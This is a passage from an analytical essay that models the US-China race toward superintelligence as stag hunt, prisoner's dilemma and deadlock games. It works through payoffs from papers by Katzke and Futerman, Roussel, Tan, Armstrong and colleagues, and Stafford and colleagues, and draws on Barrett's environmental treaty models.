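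Another risk is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. A lead is likely to be decisive only if AI improves very fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. Fast improvement also leaves less time to work out how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should consider it more likely, and its consequences worse, than someone who does not.

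They also fear that an American victory could concentrate power at home and end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its rivals, which would make a coup far easier.

The RAND model already includes war and loss of control in the shared cost. The concentration of power instead reduces what winning is worth to most citizens. It may not reduce what winning is worth to the leaders who make the decision, because they may expect to be in charge. It is therefore probably the weakest of the three reasons for a government to hold back.

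Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and think that a non-negligible chance of any of these disasters is enough to produce it. They are right if governments care only about survival. Such a government gains nothing from winning that it wouldn't get from joint restraint, so any added danger puts R above T. A government that also wants the wealth or influence that superintelligence might bring has to weigh the danger against those gains. The argument also doesn't apply to those who expect AI to improve gradually and give nobody a decisive lead. Katzke and Futerman accept this and distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more usual American aim of a general technological advantage over China.

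### How likely a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* weighs the danger against the prize in a simple model. If neither country builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. A country that builds it and keeps control gains W, which it takes from the other, so the loser gets −W. If the winner loses control, both countries lose D. Let q be the probability of that catastrophe (p already stands for confidence in the rival). Two racing countries have equal chances of winning, so their possible gains and losses from each other cancel out. The payoffs are

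R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − qD

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD.

P is above S as long as there is any chance of keeping control, and R is above P as long as there is any danger. The game is therefore a stag hunt if R exceeds T, which means

qD > (1 − q)W,

or, solved for the probability,

q > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

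This is the RAND model with different symbols. The edge from racing is (1 − q)W and the shared harm is qD. But here, greater danger both increases the shared harm and shrinks the edge, since the winner gets the prize only if it keeps control.

The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That is correct only if D is no larger than W. The post's author, a philosophy teacher, thinks 9 times W is a conservative figure for D and 99 times W is plausible, because a catastrophe would mean the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. One reader objected in the comments that W could be as large as D, and that a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing might see a personal stake in building it quickly. The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W, which the model cannot determine.

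The post also points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. With D at 9 times W, their estimates are at or above the threshold. But both men run companies, and the model depends on the estimates of the people who would sign and keep a treaty.

### Why a stag hunt can still end in a race

A country just above the threshold has very little to gain from restraint. Take W = 1 and D = 9, which gives a threshold of 10%, and suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 12%. Racing alone is then worth −0.2, a joint race −1.08 and restraint alone −1.96. Restraint gains a country 0.2 if its rival also holds back, and loses it 0.88 if the rival races. In this model the required confidence is

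(1 − q)W / qD,

which is 0.88/1.08, or 81%. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the required confidence is 0.8/1.8, or 44%.

It reaches 50% when q is about 18%. When q is between 10% and 18%, both countries would prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but racing is the safer move. In general, restraint becomes the safer move when q exceeds 2W/(2W + D).

| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of a win | Stag hunt if q is above | Restraint is the safer move if q is above |
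|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 67% |
| 9 times | 10% | 18% |
| 99 times | 1% | 2% |

The model sets the harm of losing equal to the benefit of winning. As a footnote to the post correctly states, relaxing this assumption would not move the threshold, so fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear can still prevent cooperation. Suppose losing to the rival is as bad as a catastrophe, with a payoff of −9 instead of −1, while q stays at 20%. Racing alone is still worth −1, but the value of a joint race falls from −1.8 to −5, and that of restraint alone from −2.6 to −9. The confidence each side needs in the other's restraint before choosing restraint itself rises from 44% to 80%.

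In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman write that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, so verification could be far from perfect and still work. This holds when a larger shared danger widens the gap, but in the example just given, a worse defeat widens it from 1.8 to 5 and nearly doubles the required confidence. The exception matters for their argument because their theory of how states behave treats being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, on a par with extinction.

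An example of their own shows how demanding that can be. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, with a result that is just as bad. Katzke and Futerman say that a state of the kind they describe would build. It is 80% confident in China's restraint, and it would need more than 90%. By contrast, the payoffs they use to illustrate the trust dilemma (R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0) require a confidence of only 11%. (Their table prints T and S the wrong way round, which would make it a harmony game, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

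Another change to the model makes restraint easier. The post assumes that the first superintelligence settles the outcome, by either causing a catastrophe or preventing one. Its author notes in the comments that if the loser's system could still cause a disaster, restraint might be the best move even against a racing rival. Suppose that the second country's system fails as often as the first's, and that half of these failures are catastrophic even after the first country has succeeded. With W = 1 and D = 9, restraint is then dominant whenever q is above about 22%, because the expected harm from joining the race exceeds the expected gain. No one knows how much a late and badly controlled system could do against an established one.

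### A pause that ends with a winner

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one country always builds superintelligence eventually, and a moratorium delays it and makes it safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss in a winner-takes-all contest is worth 0, and both countries lose C in a catastrophe. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

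Two equally capable countries each win half the time if they make the same move. A lone racer wins 81.8% of the time in the paper's first case. The payoffs follow:

R = 0.5

T = 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

P = 0.425 − 0.15C

S = 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C.

Racing is dominant when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 restraint is dominant. In the stag hunt range, the required confidence falls from 79% when C is 2 to 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5.

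Restraint can be dominant here because a country that pauses alone may still win, and would then do so safely. Its pause cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. This reduction is small, so it outweighs the loss of a likely victory only when a catastrophe would be very harmful.

Roussel and colleagues measure C from the position of a safe loser, so the 1.6 can't be compared directly with the ratios in the previous model. Measured from the midpoint between winning and losing, a C of 1.6 makes a catastrophe about 4.2 times as bad as a win is good. For a 15% danger, the formula W/(W + D) gives a boundary of 5.7 times. The figures differ because a lone racer is certain to win in the earlier model but not in this one.

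The paper also tries a less predictable race and a smaller advantage for the winner. With equal countries, its formulas give these boundaries:

| Setting | Racing is dominant if C is below | Restraint is dominant if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, predictable race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable race | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| A safe loser still gets 0.3, predictable race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

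Roussel and colleagues represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible by making the race less predictable. A lone racer then wins 68% of the time instead of 82%. But somebody still wins every race, so the model has no outcome in which superintelligence turns out to be impossible.

It also links speed to danger, since a country goes faster by skipping safety work. If racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, a lone racer wins 95% of the time, and the game is a stag hunt for C between 0.6 and 21. A more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a pause by one country much harder to justify. If the countries are unequal, the leader may hold back while the other races. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same move, it holds back whatever the rival does once C passes 1.4, but the rival races until C reaches 3.6.

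Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see C as higher. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by over 30,000 people, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are fair evidence that people took the danger more seriously in 2023 and 2024. But C measures the danger relative to the value of winning, so it may not have risen if governments also came to value winning more. Roussel and colleagues themselves write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

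### Why the danger cancels out in the suicide region

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes to the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared catastrophe deters nobody. In its winner-takes-all case, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost I and gains V if the system is safe. The second gains nothing. A catastrophe, with probability q, costs each of them D. The leader can therefore expect

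(1 − q)V − qD − I,

and the follower

−qD.

The term qD appears in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares them. Suppose V = 10, D = 90, I = 1 and q = 20%. Leading is worth −11 and following −18, so each country wants to lead. If D is 900, leading is worth −173 and following −180, and leading is still better by 7.

A greater danger, D, widens the suicide region, where countries race at an expected loss. With I = 1 and q = 20%, the region runs from a V of 1.25 to about 24 when D is 90, and from 1.25 to about 226 when D is 900.

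All of this assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys. Tan says so when he compares his model with RAND's, explaining that his begins with the race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. His model has no payoff for the case in which neither country deploys. In the example, that case would be worth 0 to each country, which is better than the −11 from leading, so a country that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. This is consistent with the RAND model, in which the shared cost also matters only if the rival holds back.

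Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons illustrates the same point. In a nuclear standoff, he writes, waiting means survival, so he sets the value of waiting at zero. The catastrophe then affects the decision again, and a country strikes first only if V exceeds (I + qD)/(1 − q). He argues that AGI is different because waiting offers no protection, but it would if the rival also waited.

The cancellation also holds only if the danger is the same no matter which country deploys or when. Tan lets safety research reduce the danger over time, but he compares leading and following at a single moment. Suppose a country holds back and its rival deploys a year later, when the danger has fallen from 20% to 10%. With D at 90, the expected loss is 9 from following and 11 from leading now, so the country does better to wait.

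Tan's assumption that deployment is inevitable is hard to defend while both countries are still some way from a dangerous system. Each can watch and respond to the other, so the model should explain why they would deploy rather than assume it. The assumption is more plausible near the end of the race, when a country may have to decide before it can find out what its rival is doing. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could remove the pressure in the early stages, but expects a sprint once either side is close.

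The two views make different predictions about the effects of a limited AI disaster. Tan thinks such a "warning shot" would change little unless it led governments to alter the payoffs, because D cancels out however high the estimate. In the stag hunt with W = 1 and a 12% chance of catastrophe, doubling D from 9 to 18 lowers the required confidence from 81% to 41%, so countries that had been racing out of mistrust might be able to stop.

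Tan takes the rival's move as given, so he looks for remedies that change the payoffs. One is to share the prize. If the leader and the follower each got half of V in the example, leading would be worth −15 and following −14, so neither would want to go first. Sharing requires less trust before deployment but a great deal afterwards, because nobody could then force the winner to keep its promise. The other remedy is a deposit that a country loses if it deploys an uncertified system. Tan puts the ideal deposit at twice the harm a catastrophe would do to each country, and concedes that no company or government could pay it.

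### Stag hunts about trade

Some writers call the AI race a stag hunt without assuming that AI might destroy the winner. In their *Fortune* essay *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) describe a stag with two parts. One is avoiding mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. The second is the gain from commercial AI development that benefits both countries.

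The stag hunt argument starts from the kind of good that AI is. One person's use of a model doesn't use it up. A company can withhold a model, as OpenAI did when it cut off Chinese users, but anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly. This is a good argument against the idea that one country's gain must be the other's loss. It shows that both countries can do better by cooperating than by shutting each other out (R above P), but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma.

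Suppose each country gains 3 from access to the other's technology and loses 1 in security by granting access to its own. If both grant access, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If open exchange also produces joint gains of 2 for each country, which neither could get alone, the payoff from mutual access rises to 4 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Babic and Wong would need to show that the joint gains are large enough for this, but they give no estimate.

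The cooperation they describe is also compatible with a race. They open with Donald Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee, and they answer critics of chip sales by citing cheaper electronics for American households and the leverage that comes from the world's dependence on American technology. Such a sale counts as cooperation in a game about trade, but in the game about superintelligence, the chips could help China train frontier systems faster, and the revenue could help Nvidia develop better chips.

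## When the two countries differ in position and belief

The models so far mostly give both countries the same payoffs. But American and Chinese leaders may disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and one country may be well ahead of the other. Either difference can mean that the two countries face different games.

### One worried country and one confident country

In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%, assuming a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If one country puts that chance at 20% and the other at 5%, only the first would think it is in a stag hunt.

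| Country's estimate of the danger | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The confident country races whatever its rival does. The worried country would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival won't, so it races too and gets −1.8 instead of the −2.6 it would get by holding back. The only equilibrium is for both to race. Greater worry in the worried country would not change this, because its rival will build the system anyway.

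By their own estimates, both countries still prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Only the confident country would break a treaty, so only its payoffs or beliefs have to change. Either a penalty of more than 0.5 for racing alone or evidence that raised its estimate above 10% would make it a stag hunt player. It might distrust such evidence from the worried country, which gains whenever its rival slows down.

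Two worried countries can also end up racing. Suppose both put the danger at 20%, but each sees only a 40% chance that the other is equally worried and a 60% chance that the other puts it at 5% and will race. A country that puts the danger at 20% will hold back only if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. At 40%, holding back is worth −1.56 and racing −1.48, so both race, although neither would if it knew the other's estimate.

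Learning the other's estimate in secret may not be enough. If American intelligence finds that China is worried but believes the United States is not, the United States should still expect China to race. Each country has to know that the other is worried, know that the other knows it is worried too, and so on. This is the common knowledge that the RAND researchers called for. A public declaration could help create it, but a confident country would gladly sign one too, since it benefits if its rival holds back. Slowing a leading project would be more convincing because the country would have to sacrifice progress.

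### Capability and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that differ in ability and choose how careful to be. Each of n teams draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

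A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so the larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to risk-taking.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the gain is εes/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. The two balance at

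s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. Not knowing one's own capability sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It fits today's developers less well, since they can compare their models directly.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses

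s = x/(en − e + 1).

Weak teams take more risks because they expect to lose otherwise. With two teams and full enmity, a team's safety level is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff would then be roughly s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s, so it stays behind as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader is 30% safe at full enmity and 60% safe at an enmity of 0.5, while in a tie it takes no precautions.

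Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. The figures below apply the paper's formulas to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Teams that know their own capability are tempted to take risks if they are weak, and teams that also know their rival's are tempted if the race is close. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity and µ. When µ is large, so that skill matters a lot, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so it is more dangerous for them to know each other's capability. With less enmity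 and a smaller µ, it is more dangerous for each team to know only its own.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team will win by taking risks. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. In most other cases, merging teams reduces the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust and sharing discoveries, but they concede that keeping capabilities secret could hinder both.

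No team in this model can decline to build AI, so the model covers how carefully countries race but not whether they would accept a ban.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up for two states but let the weaker one win by luck. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mk)).

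They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 10. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. When two states know their relative positions, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to get ahead if they are close. Luck makes cutting safety less tempting in a close race, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two when decisiveness, m, rises above about 6.

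The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the Soviet position might have prevented that build-up. But also in 1957, the launch of Sputnik proved that the two countries were close in space technology, and this proof started a race. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they were chosen to fit the paper's categories, so they do not test the model.

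A race can also become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built soon, and they put speed and secrecy first. If AI follows the same pattern, openness would reduce the danger early in the race but increase it late in the race.

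Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that care about disasters to different degrees. They expect democracies to care more than autocracies, by analogy with research on military casualties. When a democracy faces an autocracy that cuts corners, it chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. It is in the same position as the worried country above, but gives up only some of its caution rather than all of it.

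Neither model includes an agreement to slow down, and secrecy looks worse when there is such an agreement. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms facing a shared danger choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

### The laggard that gambles

A state that is behind can wait and hope to catch up, or it can deploy what it has. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this choice over time. In each period, each of two states sees how much the other knows and decides whether to deploy. If they wait, they may learn to make the technology both more powerful and safer. A state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses, where e is less than 1, and 0 if it wins.

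A simplified version shows the laggard's reasoning. Suppose the leader will win next month and the laggard has one chance to deploy first. Deploying has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, a 25% chance of winning, and a 64% chance of changing nothing, in which case the leader wins. The laggard counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and the leader's win as a loss equal to its enmity. With an enmity of 0.6, its expected loss is 0.6 if it waits and 0.11 + 0.64 × 0.6, or about 0.49, if it deploys, so it deploys. If its chance of winning is only 5%, the expected loss from deploying rises to about 0.61 and it waits. It also waits if its chance of winning is 25% but its enmity is 0.2.

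The full model has the same pattern. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up because it can then compete with a safer version. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level may fear getting caught if they cheat, and those far behind have given up, so a runner slightly behind is the most likely to cut across the field. The leader may also deploy early, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

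Making the technology somewhat safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard does not deploy if its best version carries a risk of disaster above about 17%, nor does the leader if the risk is above about 20%. An advance that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy, making a disaster more likely. At higher enmity, states may deploy their best versions despite the risk, so making those versions safer is more likely to help.

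Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a desperate laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a simplified game have far less to lose than a government, so this is better evidence of a common impulse than of what Washington or Beijing would do.

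In all three models, enmity makes a race more dangerous or leaves the danger unchanged. Their results for close races differ because they make different assumptions about the laggard. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the laggard is certain to lose once the leader has chosen its safety level, so a tie is the most dangerous case. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the laggard can still win, but its chance is small if the gap is wide and the race is decisive. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can act before the leader is ready, so a tie can be safer than a gap.

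### A wide lead or near-parity

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to use some of its lead to improve safety. The 2013 model supports him if capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 40% to 80%. But the model takes the lead as given and assumes that the laggard cannot win by luck. The lead is in capability, and does not include any advantage gained by skipping safety tests. Export controls that slow the rival's research would widen this lead.

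In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lead is safer than a tie if enmity is only moderate or if the laggard is too weak to gamble. When enmity is high, a lead that leaves the laggard capable and desperate is worse than a tie. Outside countries might then reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull hopelessly far ahead. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so trying to build a lead can also provoke the competitor it is meant to discourage.

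In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States should race less if China has caught up, though they doubt that it has. Lawfare published the article after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model, which many Americans took as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to go, might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

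This is a strong argument that equals should prefer a truce to a joint race (R above P), which rules out deadlock. It does not show that they would keep the truce, which requires R above T. A runner who could set off unseen after agreeing to cancel would win the money safely, so the game may still be a prisoner's dilemma. Goldstein and Salib recognise that each side would fear secret racing and suggest transparency measures like those of the New START treaty on nuclear weapons. Without a penalty or a shared danger, though, transparency only lets each country see that it is about to lose the race.

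They also argue that equals gain little from a small advance. In their example, being 5% better than a rival might capture an extra 5% of world output, while being 10% better might bring 20%. Each step ahead is then worth more than the one before, so a leader has the most reason to race. The model with luck implies the opposite. At m = 10, a country that moves 0.1 ahead from a tie raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, while a country already ahead by 0.5 has a 99% chance and gains less than half a percentage point from another 0.1. Near-parity therefore weakens the incentive to race when the prize grows with the size of the lead, but strengthens it when a narrow win takes everything. Goldstein and Salib's footrace is the second kind of contest, so it supports the truce but not the claim that small advances are worth little.

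Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, model a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian technology to countries that gave up the bomb. When the stakes are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to get a deal. Paying the laggard to stay out would also fail, because the leader would stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

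### When a confident leader sees deadlock

A leader may refuse a truce that its rival would welcome. Suppose both countries put the danger at 5%, a catastrophe is still 9 times as bad as a win is good, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both race. A country that races alone wins. The table compares a complete ban, which cancels the contest, with a slower pace, which is assumed to remove the danger but keep the leader's chance of winning at 90%.

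| Country and agreement | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, complete ban | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −1.40 | Deadlock |
| Laggard, complete ban | 0 | 0.50 | −1.21 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Leader, slower pace | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −1.40 | Stag hunt |
| Laggard, slower pace | −0.80 | 0.50 | −1.21 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A ban would require the leader to give up a likely victory, so it prefers the joint race. If the leader puts the danger at 5%, deadlock begins once its chance of winning passes 74%. If it puts the danger above 10%, no lead is large enough to produce deadlock, because even a certain victory would be worth less than the ban.

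A slower pace protects the lead, so the leader would keep to it if the laggard did. The laggard has little to lose and is tempted to cheat. It prefers joint restraint to racing alone only if it estimates the danger at more than 18%, while the leader's threshold is 2%. Negotiators seeking a slowdown would therefore have to persuade the laggard, whereas a ban would require persuading the leader. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-Chinese laboratory, which would end the contest as a ban would but also give both countries advanced AI. The leader would prefer the laboratory to both countries racing if that benefit were worth more than 0.31, and would have no reason to cheat if it were worth more than 0.5.

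Both countries can see the game as deadlock. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, both prefer a race to a ban, although they can't both be right. This could easily happen with AI because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Better information could end this kind of deadlock, even though it can make countries in a close race act more recklessly.

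### Playing for another prize

A country may care more about using AI throughout its economy than about building the most advanced system. Suppose China gains only 0.2 by reaching superintelligence first and loses only 0.2 by coming second, and that racing at the frontier would lower its payoff by 0.3. If it puts the danger at 5% and its chance of winning at 50% if both countries race, then R = 0, T = −0.56, S = −0.64 and P = −0.75. Restraint is its dominant strategy. An American government that put the danger at 20% would also hold back if it understood this, but would race if it assumed that China wanted the same prize, even though China was not racing.

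Such a country would still join the race if it expected the winner to dominate it. If China loses 1 instead of 0.2 by coming second, P becomes −1.13 and S becomes −1.40, and its game is a stag hunt. The Triple Risk paper concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and it urges the United States to avoid provoking a race. The example supports that advice, because American talk of dominance could increase what China expects to lose by coming second.

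The same preference affects which agreements such a country would accept. It could agree to a ban on training the most powerful systems without giving up much, but it would find a limit on the total number of chips much harder to accept, because it needs chips to run AI across its economy.

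## Games drawn from environmental negotiations

Most of the models of AI development so far resemble models of arms races. Economists who study environmental treaties look at a similar problem, in which countries create a danger they all share and each would rather leave prevention to the others. They use the same four payoffs but pay more attention to how harm builds up and to what treaty members can do to countries that stay out.

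### The commons problem

A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost, while every country shares the benefit. Suppose there are two countries, and a cut by either one costs it 3 and gives each of them a benefit of 2. If both cut, each gets R = 4 − 3 = 1. If only one cuts, it gets S = 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets T = 2. If neither cuts, both get P = 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Economists call it the commons problem, after the shared pasture that herders overgraze.

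If a cut costs k and is worth b to each country, making it changes a country's own payoff by b − k, whatever the other country does. The game can therefore never be a stag hunt, and neither can an arms race in which the only cost is the expense of the weapons, for the same reason. With n countries, the group gains from a cut whenever k is less than nb, but the country that makes it gains only if k is less than b, so the dilemma arises when k is between b and nb. That range runs from b to 10b for ten countries but only from b to 2b for two, because each of the two already bears half of the harm it causes.

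The economist Scott Barrett did much of the work on this problem. Barrett (1999) listed tuna fishing, pollution of the Black Sea, the ozone layer, biodiversity and climate change as problems that, in their simplest forms, resemble the prisoner's dilemma or at least share some of its features.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

By the early 1990s, governments had negotiated more than 140 environmental agreements, and about 150 countries had signed each of the 1992 Rio de Janeiro conventions on climate and biodiversity. Barrett asked whether so many signatures meant full cooperation, or whether the treaties only recorded what countries would have done anyway.

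*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the premise that nobody can enforce a treaty from outside. An injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but the court cannot make the offender appear or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore lasts only if no member would gain by leaving it. Its membership is stable if, in addition, no outsider would gain by joining.

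*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten identical countries. With Barrett's figures divided by 400 for simplicity, each unit of abatement (pollution avoided) is worth 1 to every country, and abating q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone abates one unit, because any further abatement would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members maximise their combined payoff, so when m countries sign, each abates m units.

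| Members | Abatement by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

If one of four members leaves, its own abatement falls from 4 units to 1, which saves it 7.5 in costs. The three remaining members each cut their abatement from 4 units to 3, so total abatement falls by 6 units and the country that left loses 6 in benefits. It is still better off by 1.5, so a treaty of four breaks up. If one of three members leaves, its saving and its loss are both 4, so a treaty of three can just hold. That treaty achieves 12% of the gain available from full cooperation.

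The limit of three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Under other assumptions, Barrett found that a stable treaty could have no members, a few, or every country. But treaties with many members were stable only when full cooperation would have achieved little more than the countries did alone. When many countries share a resource, one departure barely hurts the rest, so they have little reason to reduce their own efforts in response, and the prospect of that response does little to deter a country from leaving.

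Barrett also considered countries that face the same choice year after year. They could threaten to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheated, but he thought the threat was empty, because after a breach they would all gain by starting again. He therefore allowed only punishments that the other countries would want to carry out. In one numerical example in the FAO report, lowering the unit cost of abatement from 0.99 to 0.65 raises the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation from 67 to 102. For any number of countries, though, the gain from cooperating falls by more than half, because countries do more on their own when abatement is cheaper.

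This is a reason to discount the number of signatures on any declaration about AI, but it is less discouraging for the United States and China. If only two countries share the problem, Barrett's model predicts that both will sign. In the simplified figures, each then abates two units and gets a payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 without a treaty. A country that leaves expects the other to stop its extra abatement, which returns both to 1.5.

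That prediction holds only if each country would see the other leave. A country that secretly cut its abatement to one unit while its partner kept to two would get T = 2.5, and its partner would get S = 1. With R = 2 and P = 1.5, this is a prisoner's dilemma again. The prediction also holds only if no third country matters. If other states could soon build frontier AI, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would be more like the table's treaty of two, in which the eight outsiders do better than the members.

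### Disputes over the right game

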